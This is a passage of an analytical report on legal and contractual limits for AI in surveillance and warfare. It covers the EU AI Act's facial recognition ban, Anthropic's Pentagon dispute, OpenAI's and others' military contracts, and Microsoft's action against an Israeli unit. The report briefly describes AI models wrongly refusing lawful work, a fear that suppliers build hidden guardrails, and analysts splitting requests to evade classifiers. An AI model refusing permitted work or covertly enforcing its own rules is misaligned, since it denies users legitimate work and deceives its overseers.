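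The Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on what the system is used for, so it can apply to a private contractor working for an intelligence agency. If police later use the same system to investigate crime, the Act applies. Preventing terrorism can count as either national security or law enforcement, so using cameras to search for a bomber could require a judge's approval if the search is classed as law enforcement, but not if it is classed as national security. To classify the search, a checker would need the order that authorised it, which an intelligence agency is unlikely to share.

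Ireland and Denmark also have opt-outs that may free them from the live ban.

### Hungary, Italy and the 2026 amendment

The first major test of the ban came in Hungary, where parliament banned Pride marches in March 2025 and allowed police to identify participants with facial recognition. A further package of measures took effect on 15 April, according to the digital rights group EFF. EFF considers live use of the technology at such events illegal under the AI Act, and EDRi's *Legal analysis* reaches the same conclusion.

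A Commission spokesperson told Euronews (2025) that whether the AI Act allowed police to use facial recognition at the march depended on whether they ran the software live or afterwards. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who helped write the Act, said that using facial recognition there would also clearly breach the GDPR.

The spokesperson's answer was correct under Article 5, but it left Hungary little room to defend a live search. A street is publicly accessible, attending a banned march is not an Annex II offence, and a national law cannot add it to that list. The main open question is how quickly the system returns a match, which could be checked in its logs. Biometric Update's *Hungary law permitting live facial recognition at outlawed Pride event challenged* reports that campaign groups wrote to the Commission urging it to open infringement proceedings.

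Italy is a more recent test. Euronews' *KI-Gesetz der EU* (2026) reports that on 30 July 2026 its lower house halted a vote on a facial recognition and video surveillance law after criticism from the opposition. McConvey's *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk* (2026) reports that the country had switched on real-time facial recognition by 1 October. If Italian police are using it in public places, there should be an enabling law, an approval for each search and a notification to each regulator. The Commission has said it will publish member states' enabling laws online, so outsiders should at least be able to check whether Italy has one.

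The EU amended the Act in July 2026. From 2 December 2026, the amendment bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of people without their consent (AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*). More importantly for police cameras, it postponed many of the high-risk duties to 2027 and 2028, including the approval rule for later searches and the requirement to keep logs for at least six months (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The live ban still applies, but until the logging duty takes effect, an auditor may lack the best evidence of when a search began.

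Breaches of Article 5 can carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to the compliance guide *Prohibited AI Practice (Article 5 EU AI Act)*. The penalty rules took effect in August 2025. A fine based on turnover means little to a police force, but people affected can also ask a national court for an injunction. Much of the early enforcement came under other laws. In February 2026, IBIA's industry newsletter *Speed Read* described investigations and major penalties for unlawful face scraping "well ahead of full AI Act enforcement".

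### Whether the exceptions swallow the ban

Some campaigners want no exceptions. AlgorithmWatch's *Biometric anti-queer hostility in Hungary* (2025) announced a petition for a full ban on face recognition in public spaces. One argument for a full ban is that police need a working camera network to use any exception, and could then run illegal searches with the same equipment. Biometric Update's *EU reaches deal on technical details of AI Act* reports that the law professor Douwe Korff found another weakness. He noted that systems being tested in official "sandboxes" need neither a rights assessment nor registration, so police might use one in an emergency.

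Defenders of the ban can point out that the list of permitted purposes is closed. Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions* reports that Irina Orssich of the EU's AI Office told a conference that member states may only make the rules stricter. The procedure also produces evidence. If a log shows a live search on Friday evening and there is no approval or request by Saturday evening, an auditor can report a breach without deciding whether the search was necessary.

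This is a good argument for keeping records, but not for the exceptions, because a full ban could also require every camera network to log its searches. The exceptions have to be justified by their help in finding kidnapped children or stopping attacks. As written, they are too narrow to make the ban meaningless, since they exclude burglary, shoplifting and unauthorised protest. Police can avoid the ban more easily by waiting until the next day to search the footage, and a government can avoid it by giving the search to an intelligence agency.

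The annual totals will give the public only limited help in judging how the exceptions work. If courts approve 200 requests and refuse none, either police asked only in strong cases or judges approved whatever they received. An auditor would have to read the requests to find out which.

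## Anthropic's two limits and the dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's limits on military use of Claude were contract terms, unlike the EU's ban on live facial recognition, which judges and regulators interpret. In early 2026, the company and the Pentagon fell out over what those terms should say and who would apply them.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The policy had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

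### The two limits and their grounds

In the statement of 26 February, Amodei gave a different main reason for each limit. He called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values". He said fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to run them.

The weapons limit could therefore end once models improve. Amodei did not say what error rate or test would show that a model was ready, or who would judge the results. The surveillance limit has no such end point, because a more capable model would make mass surveillance easier. But reliability is also a concern with surveillance. Anthropic warned the Pentagon that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended".

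The limits allow many military uses. Amodei supports lawful foreign intelligence work and calls partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to defending democracy. Claude could therefore search a million intercepted messages between foreigners abroad, or rank targets for an officer to approve.

It is less clear how the surveillance limit applies to data an agency already holds. Amodei's worry about purchased records implies that the limit covers analysis, because Claude would be combining the records, not buying them. But the statement does not specify how many people must be monitored for surveillance to count as "mass", or whether the limit covers records obtained with a court order.

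The wording also varies. The public statement refers to "domestic" surveillance, which depends on where people are, while the usage policy refers to surveillance "of Americans", which depends on who they are. The first wording covers a foreign student in Ohio but arguably not an American living in Paris, while the second covers the American but arguably not the student. Similarly, an interceptor that can hit only uncrewed missiles may be a fully autonomous weapon without being part of "lethal" warfare.

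### The "any lawful use" memorandum

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum on AI strategy. R Street Institute's *Tech leader* quotes the memorandum's instruction to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services within 180 days (by 8 July). Hegseth also told the department to use models free of usage policies that "may limit lawful military applications".

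An all-lawful-uses clause replaces the supplier's list of forbidden uses with whatever the law forbids. The table compares the two approaches. Its verdicts are based on the wording and are not official rulings by either side.

| Use of Claude | Anthropic's limits | Any lawful use |
|---|---|---|
| Search foreigners' emails for a terrorist plot | Allowed | Allowed if the agency obtained them lawfully |
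| Build profiles of a million Americans from purchased records | Forbidden | Probably allowed, though the Supreme Court has not ruled on such purchases |
| Match every face at the Pentagon's entrance against a watchlist | Unclear | Probably allowed |
| Rank targets for an officer to approve | Allowed | Allowed if the strikes comply with IHL |
| Select and attack targets with no human involvement | Forbidden | Allowed if the weapon passes the Pentagon's review and complies with IHL |
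| Shoot down missiles while a supervisor watches | Unclear, since a person is still on the loop | Allowed |

The Pentagon was right that the law already governs both autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but the law does not forbid everything Anthropic wanted to rule out. Anthropic's limits differ most clearly from the law on purchased records and on weapons that act with no human involvement.

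### What each side offered

The talks began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two limits. From December to March, Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, exchanged emails and draft contract language.

Michael stated in a court declaration that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon could seek an exception to a red line but would have to "call Anthropic in real time" to get it. Anthropic also offered joint research to make the models more reliable, which Amodei says the Pentagon did not accept. In addition, Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if the talks failed.

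The Pentagon proposed new contract wording shortly before its deadline. Anthropic said the new text "made virtually no progress" on preventing either use (Fortune, 2026). But on 4 March, after seeing a later draft from Anthropic, Michael wrote to Amodei: "I think we are very close here." Judge Lin's order does not quote the competing drafts, so it does not show whether the two sides still disagreed over one word or a whole clause.

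At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth had already called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave the company three days, until 5 p.m. on 27 February, to accept "all lawful uses", although the January memorandum had allowed 180 days for changing contracts. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits.

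### Two cases from the negotiations

Michael's account of the phone call can also apply to missile defence, which the two sides had debated too. Suppose a crew has two minutes to decide which incoming missiles to intercept and wants Claude to choose. If the contract forbids this without exception, the crew knows in advance that it can't use Claude, and the Pentagon can plan to use other software. If the contract allows exceptions by phone, an Anthropic manager may have to decide whether to grant one during the attack. The Pentagon could reasonably reject that arrangement even if it had no interest in fully autonomous weapons.

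The contract could solve this problem by exempting defence against uncrewed missiles, much as Directive 3000.09 exempts some defensive weapons from senior review. Nobody would need to call, and the limit would still cover a drone that hunts for people.

The second case is harder to fix. In a discussion with a software vendor that supports the Pentagon, an unnamed Anthropic executive had brought up Claude's use in a military operation. Michael later cited this as evidence that Anthropic could not be trusted. According to Judge Lin's order, the record does not show whether the executive was worried about law, morality or Claude's ability to do the task, and Michael identified no attempt to stop the operation. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to this use of Claude.

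Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts, so asking questions is one of its few ways to learn whether the customer is following the contract. The Pentagon treated a question about an operation as a threat to that operation. If a supplier can neither see how its model is used nor ask, only the customer can check whether the limits are being followed.

### The case for each side

NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose. That weakens the Pentagon's claim that the limits would get in the way, but it also objected to letting a company decide what counts as a forbidden use. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people should decide the military's course, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can remove a president who misuses surveillance, but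 they have no such power over Anthropic's chief executive.

Uncertainty is the better practical argument against Anthropic's limits. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a supplier of critical AI "reserves control over lawful military uses". A commander's lawyer would have to predict how Anthropic would interpret "mass" in "mass surveillance", possibly during an operation. The uncertainty would grow if the military used several models with different limits.

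This is also an argument for making the limits precise, and the law is also uncertain in places. Under an all-lawful-uses clause, the Pentagon's own lawyers would usually be the first to settle those uncertainties. The clause makes planning easier for the military, but it does not give an outside checker a clearer rule.

Anthropic mainly argues that the law does not yet account for what AI can do. It told the Pentagon that AI changes surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address". The data broker loophole, which Congress has not closed, supports this argument.

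Another argument for contractual limits is that the executive branch can rewrite many of the rules that bind it, including Directive 3000.09. If a contract allows anything lawful, the executive branch can widen the permitted uses by loosening its policy, without the supplier's agreement. The White House's June memorandum requires national security agencies to use AI consistently with the Constitution and privacy law, and makes commanders accountable for doing so, but it gives the supplier no say if the policy changes.

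One objection to a company filling gaps in the law is that Congress should do it, because a company's policy may be wrong and the company can change it without a vote. However, a company that declines to sell a service is not making law for anyone else, and Hegseth said the Pentagon had many other suppliers. The objection is stronger when the military already depends on the product and cannot replace it quickly, and Hegseth allowed up to six months to move away from Claude.

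"Veto" also overstates how much control Anthropic had. Judge Lin's order treats it as undisputed that the company cannot view the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a deployed model. The government version of Claude gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores. The order describes the limit as purely contractual. Anthropic might never have found out if the Pentagon had broken it.

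### One company, two supply chain laws

On the afternoon of 27 February, before the deadline expired, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then ordered the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with it. The formal designations, made under two laws, followed on 3 March, and Anthropic (2026) challenged them in different courts.

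| Measure | Legal basis | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-wide ban | Trump's post cited none | District court, California | Judge Lin blocked it |
| Ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | None, as the government conceded | District court, California | Judge Lin ruled it unlawful |
| Exclusion from procurement for national security systems | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | District court, California | Judge Lin ruled it unlawful on 27 August |
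| Exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from a 2018 act | Appeals court, Washington, D.C. | Upheld 2–1 on 25 September |

The legal designation under § 3252 was much narrower than Hegseth's public order. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, from the law firm Wiley, reports that the government told Judge Lin that contractors could keep using Claude for work outside the Pentagon, and could even use a general licence to write software for one of the Pentagon's national security systems.

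Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Judge Lin held that the law concerns covert acts, not open insistence on contract terms. The government based its case on a four-page memorandum by Michael, who was also negotiating the contract. Pentagon regulations, however, assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. In the memorandum, Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against protected speech and had failed to give the company notice and a chance to respond.

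The judge gave Anthropic only part of what it asked for. She rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by ordinary means.

The appeals court had already refused in April to suspend the § 4713 designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes its reluctance to manage how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict". In September, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found that the Pentagon "had ample support" for seeing a national security risk in Claude's continued use, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority also rejected the retaliation claim and was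 concerned about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Katsas had been more concerned about future versions, because AI three months later would be "totally different from the AI of today".

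The majority's fear and Judge Lin's finding about remote access can both be correct. Anthropic may be unable to switch Claude off, but a model can refuse a task because of its training. In 2025 the ordinary commercial model refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The Pentagon tests each version before use, but tests can miss rare refusals. If a model wrongly refused one request in 10,000, a test of 1,000 requests would have about a 90% chance of finding no wrongful refusals.

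Any supplier's model could have this fault, and the government conceded to Judge Lin that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. But it distrusted Anthropic in particular and, according to Lawfare's summary, was concerned that the company might build undisclosed guardrails into its products to enforce its own moral views. A company that publicly defends limits might be more likely to train a model to observe them, but Judge Lin found no articulable basis for suspecting that Anthropic would do so secretly.

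On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree to rehear it, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026). Meanwhile, the September ruling let the Pentagon exclude Claude under the 2018 act, and Judge Lin's ruling remained in force against the wider bans.

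Other suppliers with usage limits may face pressure even without a supply chain designation. Crowell & Moring reports that the June memorandum requires national security agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

Judge Lin examined why the government had punished Anthropic and whether § 3252 allowed it, while the appeals court examined whether the Pentagon had lawfully identified a risk under § 4713. Neither court had to interpret the two limits, so the rulings leave open whether scanning every face at the Pentagon's entrance is mass surveillance, or whether a missile interceptor with a human supervisor is fully autonomous.

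## The OpenAI contract and other agreements for military use

OpenAI signed its agreement for classified military networks on 27 February 2026, the day the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic expired. It published two paragraphs of the contract the next day and two more sentences, on surveillance, on 2 March. Most of the rest is secret. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers that the outlet obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. They include OpenAI's February amendment, but the government redacted all of a section headed "System Oversight". Any reading of the published clauses is provisional, because a hidden clause could change their effect.

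### Three red lines and three clauses

OpenAI announced three red lines, one more than Anthropic. As announced, each is unconditional. The matching contract clauses all depend on other rules.

| Subject | Red line as announced | Contract text |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No "mass domestic surveillance" | No "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information, "as consistent with these authorities" |
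| Weapons | No use "to direct autonomous weapons systems" | No use to "independently direct" them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control" |
| Automated decisions | No "high-stakes automated decisions", such as social credit systems | No taking over of high-stakes decisions "that require approval by a human decisionmaker" under the same rules |

The contract opens by allowing the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, "operational requirements" and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) argues that these conditions add little, since the Pentagon decides what its operations require and could probably write the protocols too.

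Two qualifiers narrow the weapons clause. The word "independently" excludes cases where a person takes part, however slightly, and the reference to human control limits the clause to weapons for which some rule requires that control. Directive 3000.09 lets senior officials approve a weapon that selects its own targets. Suppose they approve a munition that searches for rocket launchers, and the Army wants an OpenAI model to choose among the launchers it finds. The announced red line forbids this, but the clause probably doesn't, because Pentagon policy no longer requires a person to make the choice. The clause would probably still forbid using the model to choose targets in a weapon approved only for targets an operator selects.

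The clause on automated decisions works the same way. If a model scored contractors' employees for security risk and automatically suspended base access for those it rated riskiest, the clause would apply only where some rule required a person to approve the suspension.

A clause that repeats the law can still be useful to the supplier. In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman explains that OpenAI generally could not sue over a violation of other people's Fourth Amendment rights, but could treat the same conduct as a breach of its own contract.

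### Ranking targets for an officer

Suppose an officer asks the model to rank 300 possible targets and then approves or rejects each one. The contract allows this if the strikes comply with IHL. The model does not independently direct a weapon, and the officer makes the decision that the rules reserve for a person. The announced red line and Anthropic's limits also allow it.

A critic could argue that the model has "assumed" the decision if the officer approves everything on the list without reading it. The published text gives a checker no way to decide when that has happened. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to adopt a "five-second rule" to address this, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). At five seconds per target, an officer could approve all 300 targets in 25 minutes. The rule would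 be easy to check, but it would have permitted the 20-second reviews that Israeli officers described.

### What the amendment added on surveillance

The original surveillance paragraph requires intelligence work to comply with several authorities. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and FISA requires court orders for some kinds of surveillance. The National Security Act of 1947 sets up the structure and oversight of the intelligence agencies. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, governs much of the intelligence gathering that FISA does not cover. A separate sentence allows domestic law enforcement only as the Posse Comitatus Act and other laws permit. That act restricts the use of soldiers as police.

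None of these bans mass surveillance as such. *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) points out that the government relied on FISA for the bulk collection of phone records and relies on the executive order when it buys data from brokers. The word "unconstrained" also rules out little, because a programme that monitors a million Americans under a written procedure has at least one constraint.

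OpenAI amended the contract within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the hurried deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Noam Brown, a researcher at the company, acknowledged that the first version "left legitimate questions unanswered", TechRadar reports. Under the new text, nobody may "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". The text adds that the Pentagon "understands" this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through commercially acquired personal data.

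The new ban is better than the original in two ways. It is not limited to "unconstrained" monitoring and does not use the red line's word "mass", so deliberate surveillance of even one American is a breach. It also covers purchased data, which American law mostly doesn't restrict. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by thezvi, quotes Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, who thought this part went beyond existing law if the Pentagon applied it in good faith.

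Carson then described how a hostile Pentagon lawyer might get around the new text. The lawyer could argue that analysing purchased records is not surveillance, because FISA, which the amendment cites, defines surveillance as acquiring communications with a device. "Tracking" and "monitoring" imply persistence, so a single search would not count as either. Saying that the Pentagon "understands" the limitation in a certain way might also be weaker than a promise.

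The restriction's wording about intent causes a separate problem. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, asks whether the restriction covers information about Americans that emerges as a by-product of a broader task. If it doesn't, whether a use is allowed depends on how the Pentagon describes the task. She suggests defining domestic surveillance to include foreseeable by-products of this kind, or requiring special handling whenever they appear.

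### A file of purchased location records

Laperruque's example shows how much depends on these words. US Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1% of them were Americans, the data would cover 980,000 Americans. The table applies two readings of the amended contract to requests an analyst might make about such data. The permissive reading combines Carson's hostile arguments with the government's usual position that searching data it already holds is not surveillance.

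| Request to the model | Protective reading | Permissive reading |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a named American's phone around Ohio for a month | Forbidden | Forbidden, because this is persistent tracking of one person |
| List the phones near a Tulsa street corner on one day | Forbidden | Allowed, because a single search is not persistent |
| Search the whole file for a foreign suspect's contacts | Forbidden if it foreseeably exposes Americans | Allowed, because any Americans are incidental |
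| Score every user as a possible threat | Forbidden | Allowed, because a score does not track anyone |

Two checkers would agree only on the first request. The last request is closest to what most people mean by mass surveillance, and the permissive reading allows it. Neither reading covers the foreign student in Ohio, who is not a US person.

OpenAI's exclusion of intelligence agencies would not stop any of these requests, because Special Operations Command is a combatant command, not an intelligence agency. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* reports that US Cyber Command, also a combatant command, had a $3.5 million contract with OpenAI when the company announced the exclusion.

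The exclusion still matters, because the NSA has far more data about Americans than most of the military. But OpenAI has only described the exclusion, and the two contract sentences it published in March do not mention intelligence agencies. Laperruque asks whether the NSA could reach the system through a joint task force, or get another part of the Pentagon to run a search for it. OpenAI could also agree to serve the agency later under a new contract. In August an NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) connects this with a voluntary government programme for testing models, which need not involve using them for surveillance.

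### Whether the contract freezes the law

OpenAI says that later changes in law or policy would not loosen its contract. Katrina Mulligan, who leads its national security partnerships, wrote that the company intended "applicable law" to mean the law "at the time the contract is signed". This interpretation began to matter in practice in June 2026, when President Trump ordered a new version of Directive 3000.09 and part of FISA lapsed.

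The best evidence for OpenAI's reading is that the contract cites "DoD Directive 3000.09 (dtd 25 January 2023)", which suggests that the parties had one version in mind. Tillipman considers this limited support. She would want to see whether the full contract adopts the cited laws "as in effect on" a particular day or includes later changes to them.

Howard and Versweyveld think the claim fails. They read the dated sentence as a description of what the directive requires, not as a promise. "Lawful" normally means lawful when someone acts, and parties who want the law as of an earlier date to apply write an explicit "freezing clause". They also cite *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), a Supreme Court case about savings banks whose contracts with federal regulators required them to comply with applicable statutes. The banks had to obey a stricter law that Congress passed later.

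*Winstar* supports their argument less than they suggest, because the court also held the government liable for breaking its promises to the banks. A contract can therefore make the government pay for a change in the law. A promise not to use one company's software in certain ways would also leave Congress free to legislate. OpenAI could probably have negotiated such a promise, but the published text doesn't contain one.

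The position of the date is a bigger problem for OpenAI. It appears in the sentence on "verification, validation, and testing", while the ban on independently directing weapons refers to law, regulation or policy without any date. So the contract preserves, at most, the testing rules of 2023. The years attached to the surveillance laws don't fix which version applies either, because they are part of the laws' names. Nobody reads the contract as applying FISA as Congress passed it in 1978.

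Until the lapse of June 2026, FISA required a court order to target Americans abroad. If the contract incorporates the law as it stood in February, anyone using OpenAI's system for that purpose must still meet that requirement. Otherwise, the contract stopped requiring a court order when the statute did.

### Cloud servers, classifiers and cleared staff

OpenAI argues that its red lines are more enforceable than Anthropic's because it supports the contract's wording with cloud-only deployment, its own classifiers and cleared staff. It also says it will not supply models without safety training.

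Cloud-only deployment keeps the models off "edge" devices, such as the computer inside a drone, so OpenAI concludes that the models cannot power fully autonomous weapons. This is true for a drone that must keep fighting after jamming cuts its radio link, but not for one with a working link. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* points out that an AI model in the cloud can steer a drone remotely, just as a human pilot can. Cloud deployment mainly helps with checking by routing every request through a system where OpenAI's classifiers can examine it.

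A classifier could probably catch an instruction to follow a named American, or a stream of drone video with an order to pick a target and fire. It would do worse when a breach depends on facts outside the request. In the target-ranking case, the model's input and output might be identical whether the Pentagon sent the list to an officer or straight to a launcher. An analyst could also split a month of tracking into thirty one-day searches, which a classifier would miss if it looked at each request separately. False alarms are another difficulty. If military users sent a million requests a day and the classifier wrongly flagged one in a thousand, someone with a clearance would have to examine 1,000 innocent requests every day.

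Cleared staff can learn what a project is for and where its results go, which a classifier cannot detect. According to The Intercept, the February amendment lets OpenAI's engineers work at combatant commands and in other "warfighting support settings". An engineer who helps connect the model to a launcher would know if the model could fire it without going through an officer. But the engineers are there to help the military use the system, they see only the projects they work on, and secrecy law would stop them from telling the public about a breach. According to Tillipman, Altman told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions".

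It is also unclear who prevails if a classifier blocks a lawful use. OpenAI claims "full discretion" over its safety systems, but the contract permits use for all lawful purposes. Tillipman notes that if any clause reconciles the two, it is not public. She reads Hegseth's January memorandum, which opposes suppliers' usage limits, as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms.

The Pentagon asked OpenAI for models with fewer refusals. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract version, numbered P00003, that called for "minimal refusal rates". In another document, which both sides signed on 6 February, OpenAI agreed to a version with that number. OpenAI says it rejected the phrase and that the government released an earlier draft by mistake. A government lawyer first confirmed that the released document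 was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. The Pentagon has since said that no active contract with OpenAI contains the phrase.

The denials may well be true, since drafts often contain terms that one side later strikes out. Military work would also require fewer refusals. For example, the consumer version of ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise targets for drone strikes. But when The Intercept published its account in September, the government had not released the final version and had redacted the passage under the same heading in the contract of 27 February. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which refusals OpenAI agreed to remove.

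### Layers of protection against public wording

Timing supports OpenAI's argument for layered safeguards, because a classifier can block a forbidden request before the model answers, while a contract claim comes after the Pentagon has already tracked a person or hit a target. Tillipman, who doubts much of the contract language, accepts that technical control may be the most meaningful protection in the deal.

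The legal remedies are weak by comparison. The Pentagon awarded its 2025 AI agreements as "other transactions", which are flexible deals outside the ordinary procurement rules. In papers that The Intercept obtained, OpenAI's classified deal appears as an amendment to one of these agreements. The standard process for contract disputes does not apply to such deals unless the parties write it in. OpenAI has not published the conditions for terminating the contract over a breach. Termination would mean withdrawing the whole service over a single misuse. The company might also lose in court if a judge preferred the Pentagon's reading of "deliberate".

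Critics answer that nobody outside OpenAI can check the layers, and recent experience supports them. OpenAI published its surveillance paragraph on 28 February, lawyers and its own employees found that it did not cover purchased data, and by 2 March the company had new wording. Outsiders could not check the classifiers in this way, because OpenAI has not published what they look for, how often they miss a breach or how many requests they have blocked. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products.

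Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a published list of triggers would help users avoid them. That reason does not apply to the clause that gives OpenAI control of its safety systems or the clause that excludes the NSA. OpenAI relies on both clauses in its public statements, and publishing them would not reveal anything about a military operation.

### What Google, xAI and others accepted

The public knows much less about the other suppliers' terms. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accepted "all lawful use" on classified systems in February, as a defence official confirmed in Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). Google followed in April by amending an existing contract. The details come from one unnamed person cited by The Information, a technology publication, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*.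 Axios later confirmed the "all lawful use" term through its own source. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to similar terms.

| Supplier | Permitted use | Limits on surveillance and weapons | Control of safety settings | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "All lawful purposes" | The clauses discussed above | OpenAI claims "full discretion" | Published extracts and company statements |
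| Google | "Any lawful government purpose" | Some limits, but no veto for Google | Google adjusts them at the government's request | Press reports from unnamed sources |
| xAI | "All lawful use" | No published text | No published text | A defence official |
| Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon | Similar to the above | No published text | No published text | Press reports |

If the reports are right, Google's position is weaker than OpenAI's on the most important point, control over its own filters. Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* describes a deal with limits on domestic mass surveillance and on autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, but one that also requires Google to change its filters when the government asks. Google cannot use a filter to enforce a limit if it has to remove that filter on request. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind,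 publicly criticised the deal as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

Google's public statement is also ambiguous. Axios quotes the company as opposing the use of AI for "domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight". If the oversight condition applies to both uses, Google opposes domestic mass surveillance only when it lacks appropriate human oversight.

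The Intercept found no "System Oversight" section in the Google and xAI documents it received. This is weak evidence of a difference, because the government had not yet released those companies' contracts for classified networks.

AI suppliers may also face pressure to give up control in civilian contracts. Tillipman reports that the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for civilian agencies, has drafted a clause that would stop AI systems from refusing a request because of a supplier's "discretionary policies". Under such a clause, a supplier whose filter blocked a lawful search of Americans' records could be in breach of contract.

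A supplier can also decline particular projects. In February, after an internal ethics review, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, according to Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg. Outsiders can verify a withdrawal far more easily than compliance with a secret clause, because they only need to know who is taking part. But a withdrawal does less to limit what the military builds, since another contestant with access to Gemini, Google's AI model, might use it to write the same software.

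## Microsoft's action against an Israeli intelligence unit, and what a supplier can see

In September 2025 Microsoft enforced a ban on mass surveillance against a military customer it was already serving, going further than Google, which had left the drone contest before doing the work. Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Press reports identified the unit as Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, much as the National Security Agency does for the United States.

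### "A million calls an hour"

The Guardian published the allegations on 6 August 2025 with two Israeli partners, Local Call and +972 Magazine. +972's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reported that Unit 8200 had moved recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls to Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The report drew on internal Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. The unit's own servers could store the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects, while Azure let it store the calls of millions. Several sources said the goal was "a million calls an hour".

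Some intelligence officers told the reporters that the archive had prevented attacks and saved Israeli lives. Others said the unit used it to plan airstrikes in Gaza and to find pretexts for arrests when it lacked a good enough reason. These purposes matter for judging the programme, but Microsoft has mentioned no exception for preventing attacks when describing its ban on mass surveillance of civilians.

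According to the leaked documents, Microsoft's Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, enough for about 200 million hours of audio. The reporters could not tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200. A storage total also does not identify the contents, since the same space would hold about 5 million hours of drone video recorded at 5 megabits a second.

Microsoft replied that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians and that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data. That denial is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft later found.

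### Two reviews with different results

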